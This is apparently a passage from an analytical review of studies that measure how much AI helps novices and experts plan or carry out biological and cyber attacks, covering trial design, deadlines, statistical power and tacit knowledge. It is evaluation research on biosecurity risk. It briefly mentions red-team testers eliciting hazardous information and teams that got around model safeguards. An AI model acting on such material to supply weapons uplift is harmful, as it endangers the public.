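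More than a dozen such specialists also rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant that the model provided specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several specialists independently concluded that the model "helps most where the user knows least", which supports the view that experts have less to gain in their own field. One expert warned that this impression might partly come from people's failure to recognize mistakes outside their specialty, in which case users will rate AI highest on the subjects where they are least able to judge it.

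### Specialists, generalists and AI experts

Anthropic looked at both kinds of expertise together for the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using AI and had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant diseases, and the other three were general microbiologists.

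The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of specialist knowledge, but that the specialists kept a modest advantage because they noticed technical details, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not mentioned.

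Five teams are too few to show whether specialist knowledge made a difference. If it made none, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places by chance one time in ten, so even that result would not have been statistically significant. Every team also had the model and an AI expert, so the exercise doesn't show how much either contributed. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it that way.

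The design could work well with more teams. Among both specialist and generalist biologists, researchers could give some the model and an AI expert, and others only the model. If the expert helped the generalists more, AI skill would be making up for missing subject knowledge. If the expert helped the specialists more, AI skill and subject knowledge would be complements.

The same system card provides some evidence that subject expertise and skill in using AI are complements. Anthropic staff with scientific training, acting as attackers, found that they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful information. Across all the exercises, people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. When someone challenged its overoptimistic plans, the model readily revised them.

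The ratings in these exercises depend heavily on who gives them. Of the three chemists who assessed Mythos 5.1, two compared its help to that of a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it zero. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological (CB) risk, notes that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts and relied on subjective grading. It also criticizes Anthropic for not asking third parties to check this part of the assessment, although it agrees with the overall conclusion.

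That conclusion concerns one kind of actor. Anthropic has a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, and a higher one for models that can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached only the lower threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, reports the same judgment. In June, however, Anthropic had said that the judgment was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced actors.

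OpenAI tried another approach with GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards. OpenAI told them to write short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. They found the model weak at coming up with new biological threats. The experts supplied judgment that a novice would lack, but the instructions kept their questions simple. The exercise is a sensible way to find out whether simple prompts produce dangerous ideas, but it probably understates what the same experts could have gotten from the model with their best questions.

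### Do novice trials test the wrong people?

Critics of novice trials argue that people with some training are the more realistic threat. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees working on biological weapons, and US investigators concluded that a senior scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. People like this already have laboratory skills, so a chatbot could be enough to help them with the particular gaps that remain. The critics also expect experts to benefit from a new model before novices do. If companies add safeguards only after a novice trial succeeds, they will be too late to stop anyone with training.

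The reply is that novices far outnumber trained people. In an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 untrained people for every trained one, and the same tiny share of each group wants to carry out an attack. AI raises a trained attacker's chance of success from 10% to 30%, and an untrained attacker's from zero to 0.1%. For each trained attacker, AI then adds 0.2 expected successes among the trained and 1 among the untrained. AI raises each trained attacker's chance of success by 200 times as much, yet most of the added risk comes from novices.

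The result depends on the untrained attacker's chance of success with AI, which is very small. If AI raises that chance to only 0.01%, it adds 0.1 successes in the untrained group, and the trained group adds more. At 0.02%, the two groups add the same number. No affordable trial could tell these cases apart. The interval for the difference in the Active Site trial runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, while the chances compared here all fall within a tenth of one point. Novice trials can find large gains, but a null result in one can't settle whether novices or experts add more to the total risk.

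The reply also assumes that trained and untrained people are equally likely to want to attack and would do equal damage. Training might give people more to lose, or it might attract the few who already plan to attack. A trained attacker who succeeds would probably do more harm. Any of these differences could shift the balance more than the choice of AI model.

The critics' claim that experts benefit first holds if a person needs to ask good questions, check the answers and do the rest of the work. RAND's retest suggests that in some cyberattacks the agent now does nearly all of this, so a novice could gain the new ability as soon as an expert does. In biology someone still has to do the bench work, so it seems more likely that experts will benefit first.

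Trials with experts are harder to run because experts differ so much from one another. One solution is a crossover design, in which each expert does two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and half of them start with the AI. The researchers then compare each person with themselves. If experts' scores on the two tasks have a correlation of r, a crossover study needs about (1 − r) ÷ 2 times as many people as a study with two separate arms. With a correlation of 0.6, that is a fifth as many, so 8 experts in a crossover study would give about as much information as 40 in separate arms.

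The saving depends on finding two equally difficult tasks where doing one doesn't reveal the answers to the other. People who start with AI may also learn something from it that helps them do the second task without it, which would make the AI look less useful than it is. A crossover trial with a few dozen biologists would still be more informative about expert uplift than the company studies have been so far, and it could include a group of novices on the same tasks.

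## Time

Every uplift study has to end, so time is the one input that researchers always cap. AI can raise the success rate at the deadline either by helping people who would never have succeeded or by speeding up people who would otherwise have finished late. Researchers cannot tell which happened from the success rate alone.

### The same AI at three deadlines

Suppose that everyone can finish a task eventually and that AI only makes them faster. In each session, a person who hasn't finished yet has about a 2% chance of finishing without AI and a 4% chance with it. If these rates stay constant, the share of people who have finished by a deadline of T sessions is:

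share finished = 1 − e^(−rT)

Here r is the rate, 0.02 without AI and 0.04 with it, and e is about 2.718. The average time to finish is 1 ÷ r, which is 50 sessions without AI and 25 with it.

| Deadline | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sessions | 18% | 33% | 15 | 1.8 | about 130 |
| 39 sessions | 54% | 79% | 25 | 1.5 | about 55 |
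| 150 sessions | 95% | nearly 100% | 5 | 1.05 | about 175 |

The AI halves the average time in every row, but the difference is five times larger at 39 sessions than at 150.

The difference at deadline T is e^(−r₀T) − e^(−r₁T), where r₀ is the rate without AI and r₁ the rate with it. It grows for as long as more people are finishing per session in the AI arm than in the control arm. The number finishing per session is the rate multiplied by the share still working, so the difference peaks when

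r₁ × e^(−r₁T) = r₀ × e^(−r₀T)

Solving for T gives:

T = ln(r₁ ÷ r₀) ÷ (r₁ − r₀) = 0.693 ÷ 0.02 ≈ 35 sessions

When 50% of the control arm has finished, 75% of the AI arm has finished. Under this model, an AI that doubles everyone's speed can't produce a difference larger than these 25 points, and it produces that difference only at this deadline. The ratio of the two completion rates is close to 2 at very short deadlines and falls steadily toward 1 as the deadline gets longer.

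In the Active Site trial, only 6.6% of the internet arm completed the core sequence, which would put the deadline far before the peak. If AI had doubled everyone's speed, the model predicts that 12.8% of the AI arm would have finished, an increase the trial would probably have missed.

### Waiting times and people who never finish

Some tasks have a minimum duration. Cells need days to grow, however good the advice, and a study that ends before then gives both arms a score of zero. Some people would also never finish, however long they had. Let d be the minimum duration and w the share of people who could ever finish. After d sessions, the formula becomes:

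share finished = w × (1 − e^(−r(T − d)))

Suppose d is 10 sessions and w is 60% without AI. The table compares an AI that doubles the rate with one that doesn't change the rate but raises w to 90%.

| Deadline | Without AI | AI that doubles the rate | AI that lets more people finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sessions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 sessions | 11% | 20% | 16% |
| 39 sessions | 26% | 41% | 40% |
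| 150 sessions | 56% | 60% | 85% |

A 39-session study would find almost the same uplift from both AIs. With more time, the faster AI's benefit nearly disappears and the other AI's benefit doubles. The faster AI's advantage peaks at about 45 sessions, the sum of the earlier 35 and the 10 unavoidable ones.

Researchers can get some evidence of whether AI does more than save time by plotting the share of people who have finished against time. If the control arm's curve is still climbing at the deadline, some of its members probably just needed longer. The study in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* asked participants for their best answer at regular intervals. On most benchmarks, scores rose over time with AI and stayed largely flat without it, which suggests that AI did more than save time. But the longest task allowed 13 hours, and novices without AI might start improving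 again if they studied for several weeks.

### Six days earlier

The clearest timing result in the Active Site trial was for growing cells. Hong and colleagues report that the AI arm succeeded about six days earlier on average, at 33.3 days compared with 39.3 without AI (95% interval, one to 11 days). Both averages count anyone who never succeeded as having taken about 53 days, the longest the trial could follow them on this task, so the gap reflects both how fast people were and how many succeeded.

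A rough calculation that ignores dropouts can split the six-day difference into two parts. Those who succeeded took an average of about 28 days without AI and 24 with it, which accounts for roughly two of the six days. The other four come from a higher success rate, 69% with AI against 55% without.

Even this does not show whether AI made more people capable of the task, since the extra successes may have come from people who would have succeeded a few weeks later without it. If AI only made everyone about 45% faster, the constant-rate model predicts a gap of about five days. If AI only raised the share of people who could succeed, the predicted gap is three to four days. Both predictions fall well within the interval.

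Participants also worked on several tasks at once, so a day spent on DNA work could delay their cell work. Hong and colleagues therefore treat the times as a measure of overall efficiency, not of speed on any single task.

The uplift on the warm-up task, measuring small volumes of liquid, was closer to a pure gain in speed. The median time was two days with AI and three without, and the median number of attempts was five with AI and eight without. By the end of the trial, 82% of the AI arm and 78% of the internet arm had succeeded, so comparing success rates at that point misses most of AI's effect.

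The 53-day limit was too short for the core sequence. The average time was 52.0 days with AI and 51.9 without, both close to the limit because so few people finished. The time measure therefore had the same floor effect as the success rate.

### Ahead at 21 of 22 steps

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people in each arm completed each one. More people completed each step with AI than without it, except for the last step of assembling DNA. The team estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

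Being ahead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Anyone who completed the fifth step of a task had also completed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through to later steps. The tasks are not independent of each other either, because the same people did all of them.

A lead in steps completed could become a lead in tasks finished if people had more time. The trial's schedule makes this plausible. Participants needed cells before they could start the virus task, and judging by the median times, a typical participant had about 22 days left for it with AI and eight without. The last task, measuring RNA, did not open until session 23 of 39. By the end, 18% of the AI arm and 9% of the internet arm had reached its halfway milestone, but only 10% and 7% had completed it.

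On the DNA task, more time might not have helped. In the AI arm, 29% of participants produced at least one nearly correct piece of DNA, but 16% produced both pieces without errors. In the internet arm, the figures were 24% and 18%. People who kept asking the same models might have kept getting the same wrong advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials could run longer, which would show whether the arms separate or converge.

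### What happens between sessions

The Active Site trial banned participants in both arms from studying the tasks outside the sessions, and nobody could use the study's AI models at home. The ban kept hours equal between the arms, and it probably also helped keep the internet arm away from AI, since the researchers couldn't have blocked AI on participants' own computers.

The ban could also have made AI look more useful than it would be to someone who could read at home. Suppose people finish at a rate of 0.01 per hour at the bench. In each four-hour session, people without AI read for two hours and work at the bench for two, while people with AI read for one hour and work at the bench for three. After 39 sessions, 54% finish without AI and 69% with it. If everyone could do the reading at home, both arms would spend all four hours at the bench and 79% of each would finish. The 15-point uplift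 would disappear because AI had helped only by shortening the reading done during sessions.

The ban could also have hidden uplift. Someone might spend an evening using AI to work out from the day's notes why an experiment failed, which might be harder with a search engine. The ban's effect depends on whether AI mainly replaces reading or does something that reading cannot. The trial's screen logs could show how much of each session participants in each arm spent reading, but not what they would have done at home.

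### Hours, weeks and real deadlines

The main studies allowed very different amounts of time:

- *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* capped each task at between 1.5 and 13 hours.
- Aguirre and colleagues, in RAND's cyber trial, gave participants eight hours.
- *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos pilot, allowed about three days per attempt and two attempts.
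- Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, gave members of RAND red teams up to 80 hours each, spread over seven weeks, to plan an attack.
- Hong and colleagues gave participants 156 hours over eight weeks.

An eight-hour limit may be realistic or even generous for an intruder who has to finish before a company fixes a weakness or notices the break-in. A patient actor might work two hours every evening for a year, which is about 730 hours, almost five times as long as the longest of these studies. Active Site lists the "compressed timeframe" among the likely reasons so few participants succeeded.

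In the Los Alamos pilot, the gap between the AI and control groups seems to narrow as people get more time, from 40 percentage points after one attempt to 20 after two. However, the control group's figures are inconsistent. The text reports that one control participant succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, but it gives the total as three. If the total was two, the gap stayed at 40 points.

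The pilot also suggests adding limited time as an obstacle in future studies. In the constant-rate model, a deadline of 35 sessions produces five times the difference that a deadline of 150 does, so the limit should reflect how long the actor in question would actually have.

### Time to success for a patient actor

A patient actor may succeed with or without AI, so the difference in success rates at a distant deadline can be close to zero even if AI cut a year of work to six months. If each session in the constant-rate example costs $100, AI lowers the average cost of success from $5,000 to $2,500. That can let more people afford the project, or let one person try more often.

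Speed also matters because a longer project gives the person more chances to get caught or give up. If the chance of either happening is g in each session, the chance of eventually succeeding with no deadline is r ÷ (r + g).

| Chance per session of getting caught or giving up | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80% | 89% | 9 |
| 2% | 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 10% | 17% | 29% | 12 |

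Here AI only doubles the speed, but more people succeed because they spend less time at risk. Researchers can calculate this increase for any value of g if they know the time to success, but usually not from a single success rate at one deadline.

Time to success is hard to measure because some participants have not finished when the study ends. The table shows several ways to handle this under the constant-rate model with a deadline of 39 sessions.

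| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 50 sessions | 25 sessions |
| Median | 35 | 17 |
| Average, counting unfinished people as 39 | 27 | 20 |
| Average among those who finished | 17 | 15 |

AI halves the median time, but the median can be calculated only if at least half of each arm finishes. Averaging only the times of those who finished hides almost all of the benefit, because it leaves out people who were too slow to finish, and there are more of them without AI. Aguirre and colleagues used this kind of average to estimate a 2.2-fold gain in speed for novices, so the true gain may have been larger.

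An AI agent's equivalent of a deadline is its token budget. AISI tested seven models on simulated networks and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. The larger budget required no extra skill from the person running the agent. A test that stops at a small budget therefore understates what an attacker with more money could do.

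### Time on the task and time on the calendar

A study caps time on the task, but calendar time also passes, and over a long project the models improve and users learn. In AISI's tests, models given 10 million tokens completed an average of 1.7 of 32 steps on a simulated company network in August 2024. By February 2026, with only the model changed, the average was 9.8.

Based on RAND's retest by Sperisen and colleagues, a novice who waited eight months for the agents of April 2026 would probably have done better than one who spent those months working with the chatbots of August 2025.

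Studies also take time to publish. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes an estimate by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, that length would roughly triple in the nine months between August 2025 and the publication of RAND's trial.

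Forecasters expected slower change in the laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biologists, biosecurity experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts. After learning the Active Site results, the median respondent expected 7% of the AI arm to complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Respondents had greatly overestimated the 2025 result, so they may now be overcorrecting.

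Users' skill with AI also changes over time. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected that a complete beginner with AI would show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Another said that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use the same model a few years after its release. A trial can measure current use directly, but it can measure later use only if participants have had time to learn, and few studies last long enough.

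In the Active Site trial, time on the task and calendar time can't be separated. All participants started together, so session 30 was always in August 2025, after GPT-5 had arrived. If people with AI sped up late in the trial, the cause could have been practice or the newer model. Starting participants in waves a few weeks apart would help, because people on the same date would then have had different amounts of practice. In his post for METR, Luca Righetti suggests a similar design, a continuous trial that recruits new participants as companies release new models. Each wave would need its own control arm, because the internet and people's familiarity with AI also change over time.

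## Planning tasks and execution tasks

A planning task produces a text, such as an answer or a protocol, and an execution task produces a working result. Most studies of AI and biological weapons use planning tasks, which are cheaper and safer to run. But people often use the results in arguments about attacks, which require both planning and execution.

### Two planning studies from 2024

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study comparing people who used AI to help plan a biological attack with people who planned one without it.

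In a RAND study, Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios, each specifying an attacker's aims, target and resources, and gave each one to three teams of three researchers. One team used only the internet, and the other two also had an AI model, a different one for each team. Four experts rated the biology of the 12 plans and four rated the rest of the operation, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws). An attack needs both parts to work, so RAND multiplied the two average ratings and took the square root to get a viability score. A plan rated 5 and 1 scores 2.2, while a plan rated 3 and 3 scores 3.

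OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study in which 100 people each worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. A specialist graded the answers from 1 to 10 against a rubric without knowing which ones involved AI, and a second specialist checked the grades.

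| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the planning | 12 teams of three | 50 biologists and 50 students, working alone |
| Time per person | Up to 80 hours | Up to 5 hours |
| AI | Two unnamed models from summer 2023, with safeguards | GPT-4, with safeguards for students and without refusals for biologists |
| Change in score with AI | −0.22 on a 9-point scale | +0.88 for biologists and +0.25 for students on a 10-point scale |
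| Significant? | No | No, after a correction for multiple tests |

RAND's teams averaged 3.52 points without AI and 3.30 with it, and no plan reached the 7 points that counted as satisfactory. OpenAI's accuracy figures measure whether an answer included all the key steps. GPT-4 also made the answers somewhat more complete but saved no time.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies were more useful as guides to better research than as conclusions about risk, and pointed out that the same differences in score could have been significant with more participants. That is a fair point about OpenAI's study, where people with AI scored higher. In RAND's, the teams with AI scored slightly lower, so a larger study with the same difference would have found that AI made the plans worse.

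Walsh also criticized RAND for not naming its models, which prevents comparison with later results, and for reducing each plan to a number. Two plans can both score 3 for different reasons, and AI might have fixed one kind of flaw while adding another. Walsh thought OpenAI had tested only one scenario, so its result might not hold for others. This seems a little harsh, since each of the five tasks involved a different process and biological agent, but five short tasks are still a small sample of what an attacker might need to know.

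### From "no better plans" to "no greater risk"

According to Walsh, RAND announced its results with the statement that large language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". The report itself is more careful. Mouton and colleagues write that they measured only planning, and that their results could not disprove the existence of a risk. Getting from their result to the stronger statement takes four premises:

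1. The study would have detected a difference between the plans if AI had made one.
2. The plan is the bottleneck, so help with anything else would not make an attack more likely to succeed.
3. AI helps an attacker only by improving the plan.
4. The participants had the same inputs as the attacker, including the same AI.

The argument needs only one of the two middle premises. If AI helps only by improving the plan, equally good plans give equal chances of success, wherever the bottleneck is. If the plan is a strict bottleneck, AI's help with the laboratory work does not raise the chance of success.

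### Could the studies have detected a difference?

Mouton and colleagues estimate that their exercise could detect a change of about 1.0 point in the viability score. Their published scores give a 95% interval for the effect of AI from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8. A true gain of 1.0 point would have been statistically significant only about half the time, and 80% power would have required a gain of about 1.4 points. On RAND's scale, one point separates a plan that needs "substantial revisions" from one that needs "additional effort", so the exercise could have missed an improvement that an attacker would notice.

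The differences between teams were larger than any plausible effect of the AI. Teams that had AI scored from 2.0 to 5.1. RAND ran three extra teams on one scenario, all with AI. Two of them had experience of military or similar operations but little knowledge of biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team, made up of AI experts who knew how to get around safeguards, scored highest, at 5.2.

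The chat logs suggest that the AI experts' success did not come from their skill with AI. Mouton and colleagues found that the team scored well mainly because it read the scientific literature carefully, and that it did not need the model for the central parts of its plan. The team also joined late, so only four experts rated its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' ratings by more than half a point on average. RAND concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether the team had AI.

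OpenAI's study had 25 people in each of its four groups. By the usual approximation, a one-sided test with groups of that size has 80% power only if the AI raises scores by at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large effect. OpenAI also tested several outcomes on several tasks, so it applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, the threshold for each would be 0.5%, and the detectable effect would grow to about one standard deviation.

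This correction drew the most criticism. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It could have reported a significant gain from the same answers if it had named total accuracy as its primary outcome before collecting data. OpenAI considers a missed danger potentially much worse than a false alarm.

Neither study therefore supports the first premise very well. RAND's exercise is decent evidence against a large gain from the models available in summer 2023, and OpenAI's study suggests a small gain.

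### Is the plan the bottleneck?

The two studies point to different bottlenecks. RAND's experts judged that no team had a workable plan after seven weeks, which suggests that planning held the teams back. OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to get online than it had expected, even without AI. Because biological attacks are still rare, it inferred that the bottleneck was more likely to be laboratory access or expertise.

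Both could be right, because finding each piece of information is easier than combining the pieces into a plan that works. Mouton and colleagues cite a database in which 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon. Attackers could be held back by planning, materials, laboratory skill or a preference for simpler weapons, so the rarity of these attacks doesn't settle the matter either.

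Even if planning is the hardest part of an attack, AI help with the laboratory work still raises the chance of success unless the attacker has no chance of making a workable plan. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of making a workable plan, with or without AI, and AI raises the chance of carrying it out from 20% to 60%. If the two steps are independent, the chance of success rises from 1% to 3%, although planning is still by far the harder step.

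If OpenAI is right that the bottleneck is elsewhere, its study measured help with a part of the job that was already fairly easy. Neither a gain nor a null result there would be strong evidence of whether AI helps with the difficult part.

### Does AI help only through the plan?

Someone who carries out a plan has to deal with whatever goes wrong. If cells die or a machine gives a strange reading, they have to work out why before trying again. The experts score a plan before anyone carries it out, so the score doesn't measure how well someone handles these problems.

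Suppose two people write identical plans, each with the same three flaws. After every failed attempt, the person without AI has a 20% chance of finding and fixing one flaw, and the person with AI has a 50% chance. These numbers are invented. After ten failed attempts, the person without AI has a 32% chance of having fixed all three flaws, and the person with AI has a 95% chance. A planning study would give both plans the same score and report no uplift.

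OpenAI designed its rubric to exclude this kind of learning. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps in that part of the task, on the grounds that a basic failure prevents any further success. Walsh objects that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. In a laboratory, the person who made one mistake might find it in a week and be nearly finished, while the other would still have everything to learn.

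To cover troubleshooting, some planning tests ask an AI to find mistakes in a written protocol. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, warns that spotting errors researchers have added to published protocols is not direct evidence that an AI can help someone with a failed experiment. The mistake in such a test is always in the text, while an experiment may fail because of something the person did without noticing and so wouldn't report.

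The Active Site trial offers some evidence that AI helps during the work itself, since participants with AI needed fewer attempts to grow cells successfully. In RAND's cyber trial, AI also helped novices while they carried out an attack, mainly with the first steps. These effects were modest, so the premise that AI helps only through the plan might have been roughly true of 2023 chatbots. It is clearly false for AI agents that attack a computer network themselves, because the person may never write a plan.

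### Did the participants have what an attacker would have?

RAND's teams usually included someone with a background in biology, which a lone attacker might lack, but they could not use printed materials, the dark web or sources in languages other than English. Mouton and colleagues say that more time, skill, resources or motivation could have led to a different result. OpenAI's participants had five hours, and their version of GPT-4 could not browse the web or run code. Nearly everyone finished early, at a median of about three hours, so the deadline probably didn't limit them much.

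The scenarios also gave RAND's teams hypothetical resources. A team could write that it would rent a laboratory, and the experts would judge whether the scenario's budget allowed it, but the team didn't have to rent one.

Safeguards are another mismatch. One of RAND's two models refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams that had it went back to ordinary web searches. The other model answered more readily but unreliably, and the teams lost time checking its answers. The exercise therefore measured what two restricted products added for these researchers, and it gives little evidence about an attacker with an unrestricted model.

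The largest mismatch now is the AI itself. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, argue from examples that models can already guide a motivated user toward a biological weapon. These examples cannot show how much better people do with a model than without one. But in Anthropic's 2026 trial, biologists with Claude Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than biologists with only the internet, so the null results of 2024 are out of date even as evidence about planning.

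### Do gains on a screen carry over to the bench?

The two large biology studies of 2026 suggest that gains from AI on planning tasks don't fully carry over to execution tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI gave about 3.4 times as many correct answers as those without it. If the same factor had applied to the core sequence in the Active Site trial, success would have risen from 6.6% to about 22%. Instead, success was slightly lower with AI than without, and the interval for the ratio excludes a 3.4-fold gain.

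The AI models did not lack knowledge. Luca Righetti notes in the post for METR that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the Active Site trial could use o3 from the first day.

Hong and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is who asks the questions. Experts write the benchmark questions, and their technical terms already contain much of the diagnosis, whereas a novice whose cells look odd has to decide what to describe.

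Time may also explain some of the gap. On half of the computer benchmarks, the control group had at most 90 minutes per question, while the control group in the laboratory had eight weeks of videos, articles and practice. An AI that saves a novice a week of reading could make a very large difference after an hour and hardly any after two months.

Righetti adds a reason why the trial, rather than the benchmark, could be misleading. A trial measures the model and its users together, and for months afterwards users may get better at working with the model while other companies build tools that make it easier to use. The trial would then underestimate what the models of 2025 eventually allowed people to do. Even so, a benchmark score is not enough to infer what novices can do today.

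The computer-based results predicted the direction of the effect better than its size, since the group with AI got further on most of the laboratory tasks. A large gain on computer-based tasks is therefore some reason to expect a gain in the laboratory, but a poor guide to how large it will be.

### The case for tacit knowledge

Many people who expected a null result in the laboratory pointed to tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down. The fullest account of its role in weapons work is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She argues that specialized knowledge is a greater barrier than materials. Living organisms behave unpredictably, so the people who handle them depend on experience that colleagues pass on by working together. Secrecy makes this harder, because a hidden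 program can't easily recruit experts or let them talk to one another.

If the decisive knowledge was never written down, as this argument claims, better chatbots may not help much, because an AI that learned from text can pass on only what people have written. A novice also can't describe the problem to the AI, since noticing what matters is part of the missing skill.

Hong and colleagues see some support for this in the high ratings that both groups in their trial gave YouTube. They suggest that people learn sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better from a demonstration than from text.

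But tacit knowledge doesn't explain well which tasks went badly. People usually learn to grow cells from a mentor, by hand and by eye. Yet novices did far better at this than at the other two core tasks, even without AI, and Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that it would be hard for them. AI helped least with assembling DNA, a task that begins with choices a person can make entirely on a computer.

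### SecureBio's reply

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. They work at SecureBio, the nonprofit that helped run the computer-based study. They divide tacit knowledge into expert judgment that nobody has bothered to write down, muscle memory, and knowledge a group holds collectively. To judge risk, they think it is more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn. The first two columns of the table give their estimates, and the last is a judgment about what an expert could tell from a written plan.

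| Skill | Time to learn | Would a written plan show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic techniques, such as measuring liquids and keeping things sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without | No |
| Running a protocol in order without missing a step | Weeks to months | Only whether the writer knows the order |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months | Only if the writer mentions them |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years | Rarely |
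| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years | No |

Jia and colleagues conclude that lab inexperience is a weak defense against misuse because they think the simplest route requires only basic skills. As evidence that these skills are easy to learn, they cite the roughly 131,500 biology and biomedical degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year.

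These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people had teachers and chose the subject. The Active Site trial is a better test because its participants worked on their own. Most learned to measure small volumes accurately and keep cells alive, which fits the estimate that basic skills take weeks to learn, but very few finished all three core tasks. Either eight weeks was too short to combine the basic skills, or the sequence required something beyond them. The number of biology graduates is also not evidence of whether the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills.

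If a patient person can learn the hands-on skills without AI, as the reply implies, then those skills are less of a bottleneck and good advice is more of one. Oddly, planning studies would then be more relevant to risk than critics allow, at least for attackers with a few months to practice.

### What the notebooks showed

Later evidence came from the Active Site trial's own records. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the DNA task and compared participants' conversations with the AI with their laboratory notebooks. They followed the 77 people in the AI group through the task:

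- 60 requested materials
- 33 of those used the right components
- 29 of those also used the right method
- 12 of those succeeded

In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants appeared to choose correctly because the researchers counted a request as correct if it included the right components. Many participants had also requested several other components, and their notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. The recount is based on what each person used in the last attempt.

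| Outcome for the 60 who requested materials | Original analysis | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong components or method | 4 | 31 |
| Right choices, but the laboratory work failed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

In the original analysis, 92% of the failures in this table looked like failures of hands-on skill, but in the recount that share is 35%. The other failures came from choices that a person could have made correctly without touching any equipment. Rodriguez and colleagues had expected AI to be especially useful at this step, but they found that the models often gave wrong advice about these choices. The trial's null result therefore came partly from a planning failure inside an execution task.

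The recount may overstate the role of bad advice in two ways. It uses only each person's last attempt, so someone who started with the right components, spoiled the work by hand and then switched to the wrong ones counts as having chosen wrongly. And a wrong choice isn't always the AI's fault, since a participant may have left out important information or ignored good advice. The counts also cover only the AI group, so they can't be used to tell whether people with only the internet chose any better, though slightly more of them finished the task.

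### Why 12 of 29 is an upper figure

Of the 29 people who chose correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the 21% (12 of 56) that the original analysis implied. Rodriguez and colleagues are rightly cautious in saying only that the share of novices who can do the laboratory work when told what to use "could be as high as" 41%.

The 29 were not a random sample. They had chosen correctly despite unreliable advice, which suggests that they were more careful than the others, knew more biology or were better at using the AI. Any of these would probably help at the bench too. The group is also small, so the 95% interval around 41% is wide, from about 26% to 59%.

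This selection could have a large effect. Suppose better advice had led all 60 people to the right choices. If the other 31 had then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished the task, or 32%. If they had succeeded at half that rate, about 18 would have finished, or 24%. If none of them could do the laboratory work, the number would stay at 12, or 16%, and tacit knowledge would be a good explanation, at least for those 31.

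### What newer models change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most in the trial. These models also handle badly written questions much better, which may matter most for novices. As AI gets better at working out what a confused beginner means, it shifts from complementing expertise toward substituting for it.

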